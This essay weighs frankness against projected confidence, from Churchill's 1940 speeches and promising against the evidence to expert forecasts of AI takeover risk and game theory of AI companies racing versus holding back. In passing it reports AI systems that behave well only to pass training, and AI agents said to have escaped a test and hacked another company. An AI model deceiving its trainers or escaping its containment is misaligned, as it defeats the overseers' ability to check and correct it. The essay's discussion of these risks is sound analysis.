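Churchill made his own case for projecting confidence in a telegram to the French premier, Paul Reynaud, on 28 May. He wrote that by showing they still had stout hearts and confidence in themselves, the British would strengthen their hand in any negotiations and draw the admiration "and perhaps the material help" of the United States. So he was thinking of the Americans as well as of morale at home. He later claimed in the memoir that the end of his 4 June speech had influenced American decisions, which is plausible,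 but he was judging his own speech. At the time, he was also telling Roosevelt, the American whose help he most needed, how badly things might go.

Churchill's confidence seems to have done most harm when it was sincere. In mid-May he told the Cabinet, which relied on him for military news, that Reynaud's message of defeat was "alarmist". On 21 May he said the situation was better than the more obvious signs suggested. *To Continue Alone?* concludes that his refusal to accept that the battle was lost helped delay recognition of France's defeat. Ministers and service chiefs did not order as full an evacuation as possible until late on 25 May.

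In June, after the rescue from Dunkirk, Churchill sent more troops to France although the campaign was plainly lost. Hastings credits the commander there, Sir Alan Brooke, with insisting on an evacuation that saved almost 200,000 men. Like the climber who overrates his leap and ignores the path, Churchill chose badly because he misjudged the odds. He could have withdrawn from Normandy and remained committed to fighting Germany.

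### How listeners reacted

In *The Roar of the Lion* (2013), Richard Toye, a historian at the University of Exeter, examined how people received Churchill's speeches at the time. According to a review published by the CIA, he went beyond newspapers and Gallup polls to two little-used archives. One held reports by Home Intelligence, the branch of the Ministry of Information that monitored morale. The other belonged to Mass-Observation, a research organisation that asked ordinary people to keep diaries of their own opinions and those of people around them.

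Toye found much more disagreement about Churchill's speeches than is usually remembered. He told the University of Exeter that many people thought Churchill was drunk during the "finest hour" broadcast, in which he repeated his speech of 18 June. According to the publisher's summary on NetGalley, some speeches excited many listeners but left many others depressed and disappointed, and some led to arguments at home or at work.

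The Ministry of Information's Home Intelligence report for the following day, *Public Opinion on the Present Crisis* (1940), records slightly less depression than before and "varied reactions" to the speech. People thought it courageous and hopeful, but many commented on Churchill's delivery, and his references to France revived anti-French feeling. Those who praised the speech liked its frankness, and they don't seem to have needed protecting from the truth. One said, "He gives bad news frankly", and another welcomed "the sort of facts and figures we want".

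Toye concludes that there is "little evidence" that the early speeches made a decisive difference to the British people's will to fight on, which is a weaker claim than that they made none. Diarists aren't a random sample of the public, and we can't learn from any archive how Britain would have behaved without the speeches. Gilbert thinks the broadcast inspired people who were hearing the words for the first time. According to the International Churchill Society (2015), Churchill's popularity was soaring by the autumn, but by then the air force had also done well in the Battle of Britain, which would have helped any prime minister.

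Hastings gives Churchill more credit, saying that he roused ordinary people to an extraordinary sense of their destiny. He quotes Eleanor Silsby, an elderly psychology lecturer in London, who wrote in July that she was proud to have the honour of "fighting alone". But she could have felt this without Churchill's influence. Churchill himself said that he had expressed sentiments of resolve the public already had, which he could do "because they were mine also".

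If morale was already fairly high, the speeches had little room to raise it, and *a* in the straight-line response curve may have been small. The summer's outcome also depended heavily on pilots, aircraft and the navy. Gilbert reports that weekly aircraft production had risen from 245 to 363 by the time of the 18 June speech, and better speeches could not have made up for a failure to build aircraft.

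Churchill's resolve probably mattered more inside the government, where a few people could decide to stop the war. On 28 May, with Halifax still pressing for an approach to Italy, Churchill addressed the ministers outside the War Cabinet. One of them, Hugh Dalton, wrote in his diary, quoted in the International Churchill Society's *The Battle of Britain*, that Churchill said the long island story should end only when each of them lay "choking in his own blood upon the ground". Churchill was hardly predicting success, but the ministers' support helped him win the argument that day.

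### Promising against the evidence

"We shall never surrender" is a promise, and people usually take a promise as a sign that the speaker expects to keep it. What if he doesn't? Draghi had a simpler task, because a central bank can always create the money it has promised to spend. But people constantly promise hard things, such as to give up smoking or to stay faithful, although they know that many who make such promises break them. The philosopher Berislav Marušić, in *Promising Against the Evidence #1*, sets out the problem, which goes like this:

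1. You promise something sincerely only if you believe that you will do it.
2. You may rationally believe only what your evidence supports.
3. For many hard actions, your evidence says there is a significant chance that you won't succeed.
4. So when you promise one of them, you seem to be either insincere or irrational.

Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, rejects step 2 for actions that are up to us. For example, a runner who has kept only 30 per cent of her resolutions to exercise might resolve to train for a marathon. A second runner is perfectly disciplined but must win a lottery to get a place, with a 30 per cent chance. An outsider might give both the same odds of running. The second runner has no control over the draw, but the first can settle the question by continuing to train, so her reasons for running bear on what she should believe she will do.

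Marušić considers treating your own future conduct purely as something to forecast a form of what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, in which you deny that the choice is yours. He also considers it bad faith to suppose that making a resolution is enough, however hard it is to keep. In 3:16 AM's *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, he says more generally that something is wrong with looking at people as objects of prediction.

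The most serious objection is that people often need the prediction to act responsibly. Suppose a professor who nearly always misses deadlines agrees to review a book. If he considers only how *hard* it will be to finish on time, he may decide to rely on willpower. If he admits that he will probably fail, he has a compelling reason to block the internet or turn the job down. Marušić accepts that we should sometimes take an outsider's view of ourselves when planning around our weaknesses. But then it is hard to see why the same evidence shouldn't count when the professor makes the promise.

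The person who receives the promise has an even stronger claim to be told the odds, because she will make plans that depend on it. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić acknowledges that someone who promises against the evidence risks misleading her. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz (2015) therefore argues that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise only to try. Marušić (2017) replies in *What's wrong with promising to try?* that this is often wrong, and always wrong when the action is entirely up to us, because it then presents a choice as something that circumstances might prevent.

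Each of them seems to be right about part of the problem. It is shabby to say "I'll try to be faithful" at a wedding, but honest to say "I'll try to get the rope to you" in a storm. On 4 June Churchill used both "try" and a flat promise, each in roughly the right place. He said the government would *try* to hold the island, which depended partly on the Germans, and promised that it would never surrender, which depended mostly on the government.

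### When success isn't up to the speaker

Even the flat promise to fight on depended on the support of Churchill's colleagues. On 18 May he had telegraphed Roosevelt, "We are determined to persevere to the very end". A New York Review of Books review of a history of the crisis observes that he should have written "I", because he had yet to persuade the War Cabinet. Draghi would later speak for his colleagues in the same way, without first securing their agreement. By 4 June the Cabinet supported Churchill, so the promise was much better founded. Reynaud was also personally willing to fight on, but he warned the British that others might replace him, and they did.

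A cabinet can deliberate and bind itself, so its members can sensibly ask what *we* will do. Larger groups find this much harder. If keeping a promise requires 100 people to do their part, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of success is 37 per cent. With 500 people it is below 1 per cent. Real groups can often survive some defections, and their members influence one another, but no single member can settle what all the others do. On Marušić's account, each member may believe "I will do my part" despite a poor personal record, but his argument does not justify the same confidence that everyone else will.

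People have even less control over the outcome when it depends on an unsolved technical problem. Suppose every AI developer did its utmost, and this gave humanity a 40 per cent chance of solving technical alignment in time. A researcher who tends to abandon projects could still promise to work on the problem for five years, because staying is up to her. But if she promised that the work would succeed, she would be like the runner waiting for the lottery, because her resolve could not improve the odds.

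## "Death with Dignity": should an expert who expects failure say so?

A researcher who can't promise that alignment will succeed has to decide how much of her pessimism to share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shared all of his in a post on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve technical alignment, or even try very hard, and that the remaining goal was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Although he chose the date and title as a joke, he meant the forecast seriously.

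Haggstrom credits Yudkowsky with creating this field of research almost single-handedly in the 2000s, which is why many people working in it admired him. Haggstrom at first feared that hearing him call the project hopeless would demoralise them, and thought Yudkowsky might have shown more humility. One reader on the forum said the post had brought them to tears. Another said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts had the problem under control.

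### Working for small gains in the odds

Yudkowsky did not tell anyone to stop trying. He proposed a goal that people could pursue without expecting to succeed, which was to improve humanity's odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds, so that every doubling of them earns the same credit, however low they were to begin with:

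| Chance of survival | Chance after the odds double | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Someone who thinks humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of averting catastrophe may struggle to find the motivation to raise it by a tenth of a percentage point. Yet doubling the odds ten times would raise the chance to just over 50 per cent. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this, because he expected more nasty surprises than pleasant ones.

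The odds rise whenever the chance does, so a person choosing between two projects with known effects would pick the same one on either measure. The new measure only makes the work feel more worthwhile. If that is enough to keep the people who adopt it working without believing in success, then premise 2 of the defence, that effort depends on this belief, is false for them.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, accepts the goal of improving the odds but calls Yudkowsky's framing demotivating and depressing. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. People would do much the same work under either framing, and neither requires anyone to overstate the chance of success.

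### Assuming the problem away

Yudkowsky also gave several reasons against a common way of keeping one's spirits up. A researcher whose plan faces serious objections may reason that if the objections are right, everyone is doomed anyway, so she may as well assume they are wrong.

People rarely stop at one such assumption. The researcher might assume that her method will work on more capable systems, that rival companies will adopt it, that governments will enforce it, and that there will be enough time. If each assumption independently has a 0.3 chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 0.008, so she is planning for a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

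Yudkowsky also thought that if humanity survived, it would probably be through luck that nobody had planned for. People who had kept an accurate picture of their situation would be ready to use it, but those who had relied entirely on one unlikely assumption would not, like the climber who is so sure of his leap that he never looks for the path. In the meantime, their schemes would take money and talent from better ones.

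The card player shows the limit of this argument. If only one card can save him, he should play as though it will come, but he can do that without believing it will. He has counted the cards and knows that his chance is perhaps one in twenty, so he doesn't bet his house on the hand.

Yudkowsky was equally opposed to lying to other people about how much hope there was, even to raise morale or money. He argued that if well-meaning people lie whenever the cause is good enough, nobody can rely on what they say. If a real opportunity then appeared, they would struggle to coordinate with anyone because they would first have to undo their deceptions. He added that he had tried for a while to avoid alarming people, and that it hadn't particularly worked.

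### Karnofsky's more hopeful estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed that people should work to improve the odds but thought the odds were much better. In *Success without dignity* (2023) he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent, even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

Karnofsky imagined catastrophe being averted in two stages. First, developers might align AI systems of roughly human ability fairly easily. Such systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may pick up the idea of doing what a supervisor intends. Developers could also train other AI systems to argue that a given system is dangerous. Second, safe systems might come to outnumber dangerous ones, and could help with alignment research or demonstrate the danger persuasively enough that governments act. Karnofsky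 admitted that many people would find this vague and wishful, but he argued that flawed measures may still work, just as a bed net with holes may still keep someone from catching malaria.

Part of his hope rested on how developers trained models in early 2023, mostly by having them predict text, with very little reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for its results). He guessed this would get worse, and this reason for hope has since weakened. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks worried him most, and that developers were clearly moving towards it.

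Karnofsky said his estimate was "not meant to make anyone relax". In the table above, doubling the odds is worth about 80 times as much to someone who starts at 10 per cent as to someone who starts at 0.1 per cent. He was encouraging people to work harder by telling them what he believed rather than by projecting confidence.

The two estimates also justify different work. Karnofsky observed that people who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to buy time and look for brilliant researchers. He thought many ordinary things would help, including better computer security and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that the first view appealed to people who disliked that sort of work, though their dislike doesn't make their estimate wrong.

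### Why the difficulty matters

Haggstrom came to favour Yudkowsky's frankness after seeing a scale of alignment difficulty that Chris Olah published in June 2023. On this scale, alignment may be as easy as building a steam engine or as hard as solving P versus NP. Olah thought people should spread their probability estimates over the whole scale because nobody knows how hard the problem is. He also thought it very important to narrow the range, since a harder problem calls for different methods.

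If Yudkowsky, after decades of work on alignment, thinks the problem is near the hard end of the possible range, other people need to know that. Haggstrom argues that if Yudkowsky pretended to share the more common view, he would strengthen a false consensus, which might lead a developer to release an AI system that looked safe in the laboratory but wasn't safe outside it. Haggstrom finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but thinks an expert can reasonably do no more than give his own judgement, which others can then weigh against what other experts say.

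Hubinger says the two levels need different methods. At the steam-engine level, developers can read what a system did, spot the bad behaviour and train it away, and Hubinger expects them to manage this. At the Apollo level, systems become too clever for their supervisors to check, and some may behave well only to get through training. Researchers would then need ways to examine a system's internal workings. They would also need to practise on models they had deliberately misaligned, to find out whether their methods could detect and fix the problem.

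Hubinger thought the Apollo level was still very possible, and he gave numbers for particular dangers. In early 2024 he put the chance that text prediction alone would cause catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10 per cent. By late 2025 he had lowered it to 1 to 5 per cent, because models had grown much larger without this happening. Readers can see what changed his mind, which they couldn't do if he had only tried to sound hopeful.

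Frankness about difficulty can also attract money, since funders who hear that the problem is nearly solved have less reason to give more. *How hard a problem is alignment* notes that the Apollo programme cost roughly $200 billion in today's prices and argues that clear evidence of a problem on that scale would be a strong reason to increase funding dramatically.

### More effort on the wrong methods

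Optimism could increase effort and still lower the chance of success. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard and a 30% chance that it is easy. Developers use careful methods if experts are frank, whereas optimistic-sounding experts lead more people to work on the problem but with lighter methods, because they think it is easy.

| What experts do | Success if hard | Success if easy | Overall chance of success |
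|---|---|---|---|
| Speak frankly: careful methods | 20% | 90% | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.41 |
| Sound optimistic: more effort, lighter methods | 2% | 95% | 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.30 |

The extra effort helps a little if the problem is easy, when success was already likely, and does almost nothing if the problem is hard. Overall, optimism lowers the chance of success by 11 percentage points.

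The developers in the second row needn't be lazy or reckless to choose lighter methods, since they are reasoning correctly from what the experts told them. On these figures, lighter methods are the better choice whenever the chance that the problem is hard is below about 22 per cent. If the experts have led the developers to believe that this chance is 10 per cent, the developers will expect lighter methods to succeed 86 per cent of the time and careful ones 83 per cent.

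Demoralisation could change the result if frankness drove away so many researchers that careful methods succeeded less often in both cases. Frankness would still do better unless the success rates of those methods fell by more than about 27 per cent. Nobody knows how large the fall would be, but a defender of optimism needs to weigh it against the benefits of frankness, rather than count only the extra volunteers that optimism attracts.

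A speaker could avoid the misdirection by saying that alignment is very hard but that humanity will manage it anyway. Listeners would then have a reason to use careful methods. But if the speaker privately gives success a probability of 0.41, she is still telling them something she doesn't believe. The example also applies only to people who choose or fund methods, or regulate the companies that do, and most members of the public are not among them.

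Exaggerated pessimism can also misdirect effort. If alignment is really at the Apollo level, an expert who persuades everyone that it is impossible will put them off methods that would have worked. Pessimism did redirect MIRI's efforts. According to *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), the institute made public communication and policy change its top priority because it had grown more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time. It continued to support some technical research. Whether this shift was wise depends on whether MIRI is right about how hard alignment is, but its staff plainly hadn't given up.

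### The case for saying less

Frankness has drawbacks. Haggstrom concedes that pessimism about technical alignment may be somewhat self-fulfilling because it demoralises people, although he thinks the effect is much smaller than for pessimism about cooperation. Recruitment may suffer more than morale. Established researchers have colleagues and unfinished projects to keep them going, but a student who hears a field's founder call it hopeless can easily choose another field. The reader whom Yudkowsky's post recruited is a counterexample, but people who chose other fields because of it wouldn't have left a comment saying so.

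Frightened people may also do harm. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) describes how a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams argues that belief in a coming apocalypse makes people more willing to take extreme action, though a handful of cases can't show how often this happens. She still considers it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about the risks, and she objects more to lurid language than to pessimistic estimates.

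In September 2026, Carissa Véliz went further and claimed that panic over such forecasts itself raises the risk, because it paralyses some people and makes others hand power to whoever promises safety. In The Irish Times she also warned against technology companies that sell "risk management while increasing systemic risk". This fits the argument of her book *Prophecy*, published that April. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI describes her as arguing that predictions are often instruments of power.

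Her second mechanism seems more worrying. A company that says AI may kill everyone, and that only a careful company can prevent it, is also asking for trust and favourable laws. But Véliz doesn't measure either effect. She also thinks the lower forecasts are probably closer to the truth, so on her view the warning harms the public and is mostly unneeded. Someone who thinks the danger is much higher could accept everything she says about panic and still think the warning does more good than harm.

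Her argument doesn't favour projecting confidence either. An expert who worries about panic can speak calmly or turn down the interview without announcing a chance of success that she doesn't believe in.

### Argument or temperament?

Listeners may also discount an expert's gloomy forecast because they think he is gloomy by nature. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), respond to this objection in *Are you just pessimistic?*. They say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They even think humanity could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely, given much more time.

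They also reject the idea that hopeful and frightening stories about AI cancel out. Suppose somebody predicts that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. You could invent hundreds of stories in which this happens, but it would still be very unlikely, because so many other things could happen instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome from superintelligence is similarly narrow. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

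1. Researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human, and will probably succeed at some point.
2. Current methods give people very little control over what such an AI would aim for.
3. It could aim for many different things, and most of them would be bad for humans.
4. So the result will probably be bad.

The list of technologies they like is good evidence that they aren't pessimists by temperament, though it doesn't show that they are right about AI. The whale example is less convincing, because nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, whereas developers are trying to produce AI that does what people want. The argument therefore depends on step 2, which Karnofsky disputes because he thinks ordinary training might give people enough control.

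Yudkowsky and Soares add that a reader who can only say "maybe it's fifty-fifty" already has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. They want people to understand the problem as well as fear it, because otherwise governments may respond with the wrong policies, a concern that extends Haggstrom's point about methods to laws.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said in September 2026

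Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, some experts were projecting more confidence than they felt.

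Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise advanced AI, said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Newspapers sometimes merged these statements. The Irish Times reported a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2030, but Coxon gave no number and Hubinger's covers ten years. Hubinger's number also allows up to a 90 per cent chance that AI doesn't kill everyone in that time, so, unlike Yudkowsky, he wasn't predicting failure. His remark about the missing plan is probably more useful than his number to anyone deciding what to fund or regulate.

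### How the public responded

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

Many people were alarmed, but many already had been. Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The questions differed, so the ten-point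 gap doesn't measure a change in opinion.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who worry about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Reuters and Ipsos, who have asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent said so in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 per cent in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's had a similar number, chance could easily produce a 3-point difference.

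Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger. OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace in the same month. Lichtenberg points out that opinion had also turned against data centres in February and March. He suggests there may be an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true or false claims, so we can't judge whether Coxon was right from the size of his audience.

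People did say they wanted action. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. But by late September the federal government had done little, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

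There are also some signs of the paralysis Véliz fears, though most are impressions. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, wrote that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do, and complained that Coxon hadn't told them. SmarterArticles describes people who read the warning and then, perhaps within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an e-mail. That may be resignation, but it may also be common sense, since one person's e-mail doesn't affect whether AI kills everyone. None of these polls asked people whether they had given up.

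Others dismissed the warning, accusing the companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. This is a weak charge against Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. It is harder to rule out for people who stayed, although publicly saying that their employer has no plan would be poor advertising.

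In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and may now believe it. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC, the presenter said only "Wow". Ball wanted journalists to ask where such numbers come from. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by Hubinger's agreement than by Coxon's resignation. In his title he treats the estimate as a threat, which is a natural way to hear it from someone whose company is still building the technology.

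## Agreeing to slow down AI: when trust in others creates cooperation

AI companies keep building a technology that some of their own researchers fear, partly because stopping alone seems pointless. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that the people building American AI increasingly thought they might have to slow down, but that no company could risk doing it alone. If each developer would slow down only when it expected the others to, their beliefs about one another could determine the outcome, as investors' beliefs did in the euro crisis.

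Haggstrom therefore worries much more about pessimism over cooperation than about pessimism over technical alignment. Still, someone who is pessimistic about either has more reason to work on the other.

### Aschenbrenner and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was far gloomier about cooperation in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) by 2027, and wanted the United States to race to build it. *Against racing to AGI*, which argues for cooperation, quotes his view that superintelligence will give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake.

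Haggstrom knew of no more insightful account of the leading AI companies than Aschenbrenner's, but he disliked its recommendations. As Haggstrom read him, Aschenbrenner was optimistic about technical alignment without properly explaining why, and thought it impossible that the Chinese Communist Party would hold back unless a clearly superior United States forced it to. Haggstrom considers this combination very dangerous. Anyone who holds both views will think that racing is fairly safe and that there is no alternative.

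Other critics suggested that Aschenbrenner was helping to cause the race he described. In *The Leopold Model*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who reason this way never ask whether their reasoning causes the race. In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, Hanania remembers a class with the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who sometimes went to China and told people there that conflict with the United States was practically inevitable. Hanania thinks the surest way to start an arms race is for both sides to believe one is coming.

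This is plausible, but it depends on what Chinese leaders would do if Americans spoke differently. If they would race anyway, Aschenbrenner's claim is an ordinary true prediction. It is self-fulfilling only if some assurance would have led them to hold back. Checking his record doesn't tell us which. *How did Leopold do* (2026) compares his predictions, including an inevitable arms race, with evidence up to March 2026, but a race by then would fit both explanations. Merton described the same problem with prophets who cite the outcome as proof that they were right.

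### A game in which trust pays

In 1990 the economist Robert Aumann described a game that shows how trust between rivals can create cooperation. His numbers fit two AI developers who must each decide whether to hold back or race, though he wasn't writing about AI. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff, and the second is developer B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
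| **A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both developers do best if both hold back. But a developer that holds back alone gets nothing, while one that races gets at least 7.

Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 9*q* to A on average. Racing is worth 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*), or 7 + *q*. So A should hold back only if

9*q* > 7 + *q*

which means that *q* must be above 7/8, or 0.875. A needs this much trust because it is risking 7 points to gain 1. If B holds back, A gets 9 instead of 8 by doing the same, but if B races, A gets 0 instead of 7.

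If each developer thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 5.4 and racing 7.6, so both race. If a statement raises both estimates to 0.9, holding back is worth 8.1 and racing 7.9, so both hold back, which makes the statement true. The 0.9 estimate was even too low, because the chance that both hold back is now 1. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable outcomes, like panic and calm in a bond market.

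A statement that raised the estimates only to 0.85 would have changed nothing, and one that reaches only one side is worse than no statement. Suppose American developers are convinced that China will hold back, but Chinese developers still put the probability of American restraint at 0.6. The Americans hold back and get 0, while the Chinese race and get 8. A speaker who wants to create cooperation must therefore convince both sides, but many speeches about AI reach only one.

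The game also shows how confidence about alignment could undermine an agreement. Aumann's payoff of 7 for a race is high, which fits the view that alignment will be easy. People who think a race would probably end in catastrophe may value it at only 3. With the other payoffs unchanged, they need a *q* of only 0.75 to hold back. If each side thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the other will hold back, both will hold back as long as they value a race at 3. If they become convinced that alignment is nearly solved and value a race at 7 again, 0.8 will no longer be enough and both will start racing.

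### Why an assurance may prove nothing

Aumann devised the game to make an objection. He thought that talking beforehand wouldn't help the players, even if they agreed to cooperate. Applied to developers, his argument goes as follows:

1. A developer that plans to hold back wants its rival to hold back too, because it then gets 9 instead of 0.
2. A developer that plans to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 8 instead of 7.
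3. So either developer has a reason to announce that it will hold back.
4. So the rival learns nothing from the announcement, and has no reason to change its estimate.

When two drivers meet on a narrow road and one signals that she will keep left, the other can believe her, because a false signal would get her hurt too. But an AI developer that falsely promises to slow down benefits when its rival believes the promise.

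The economist Joseph Farrell discussed this kind of case in 1988 and replied that the order of events matters. If the speaker has already decided to race, the objection is compelling. But if she speaks first and decides afterwards, her assurance could be a commitment that she has good reason to keep. As long as she expects her rival to believe her, she gets 9 for holding back and 8 for racing.

### What happened when players could talk

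Two groups of economists tested Aumann's objection with students and real money. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), 162 people in Barcelona played ten rounds against anonymous, changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked a slip of paper to show their intended move, but was free to make a different one. In the table of results, "cooperated" means the player chose the move that corresponds to holding back.

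| Version of the game | Players who cooperated | Pairs in which both did |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 35% | 16% |
| Message first, then the move | 91% | 86% |
| Move first, then the message | 47% | 38% |
| Message first, but cheating pays best | 10% | 2% |

When senders sent their message before choosing a move, talk worked extremely well, and it worked just as well with Aumann's exact payoffs as with milder ones. When everybody knew the sender had already chosen a move, Charness couldn't statistically distinguish the results from those with no messages. Farrell seems to have been right that the order matters.

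The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A player whose partner cooperated earned 120 pesetas by cheating and 90 by cooperating. About four in five senders still promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those kept their promise.

Clark, Kay and Sefton got much worse results in Manchester from a game that also required a *q* of 7/8 (*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, 1997). Both players announced their intentions at the same time, by computer. Both promised to cooperate on 130 occasions, but both kept the promise on only 32 of them, or 25 per cent. In a similar game, where a player who planned to play safe didn't care what the other did, pairs kept 93 per cent of such agreements. Aumann's reasoning explains this difference well, since the payoffs were otherwise very similar.

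Talk raised the share of Manchester pairs in which both players cooperated from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, but it also raised the share in which only one did from 27 to 47 per cent. In each of those pairs, the trusting player got nothing. These frequencies imply that average earnings fell slightly, from about 649 points a round to 638. In Barcelona, with Aumann's payoffs, messages had raised average earnings from about 67 pesetas to 84. So the same kind of assurance can leave people much better off or slightly worse off, depending on how many keep it.

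Nobody knows exactly why the results differed. Charness suggests that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, that people may trust a written message more than one on a screen, or that the students in Barcelona expected more of each other. He also notes that in earlier experiments by other economists, small fixed groups learned to cooperate while large ones failed.

Promises from leaders of AI companies may be more credible than those from anonymous students, because the leaders have reputations to lose. But they often speak after their companies have bought the chips and planned the next model, which is closer to the version in which messages did little. There are also more than two companies. If restraint works only when five rivals all hold back, and each independently has a 0.95 chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.77, well short of 7/8.

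### How evidence and inspection help

Aumann's objection applies to assurances that a developer would give whatever it planned to do. An assurance is informative if a developer planning to race would be much less willing to give it than one planning to hold back. Suppose a rival has a 0.6 chance of being the kind that would hold back. If both kinds promise to hold back, the estimate stays at 0.6. But suppose every developer planning to hold back would admit outside inspectors, and only one in ten of those planning to race would. After a rival admits inspectors, the chance that it will hold back is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.04), or about 0.94. That is high enough for restraint, and the chance would still be high enough if one in five racers admitted inspectors.

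Inspection also changes the payoffs, because a developer that discovers its rival is racing can go back to racing. Suppose each side has a chance *d* of catching the other racing before falling behind, in which case both get 7. A developer that holds back against a racer now gets 7*d* on average instead of 0, and one that races against a rival holding back averages 8 − *d* instead of 8. The trust a developer needs to hold back falls to 7(1 − *d*)/(8 − 6*d*).

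The table compares this with other changes, each made separately to Aumann's game.

| Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.875 |
| Holding back alone is worth 4 instead of 0 | 0.75 |
| Each side catches a racing rival 65% of the time | 0.60 |
| The law imposes a penalty of 3 points for racing | 0.50 |
| Each side catches a racing rival 90% of the time | 0.27 |

If inspections work about two times in three, developers who think each other just over 60% likely to hold back would already do so themselves. They wouldn't need speeches to raise that figure to 90%. Inspections are useful because they let developers cooperate when they don't trust each other very much.

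Inspection matters even more if AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. If superintelligence gives its owner the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects, racing alone might be worth 12, more than the 9 for mutual restraint. A developer should then race even if it is sure its rival will hold back, so no confident statement about the rival could help. But if each side catches the other racing more than 60 per cent of the time, racing against a rival who holds back is worth less than 9 on average, and trust becomes useful again. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else. This may be the most important disagreement about the race, because it determines whether trust can make a difference.

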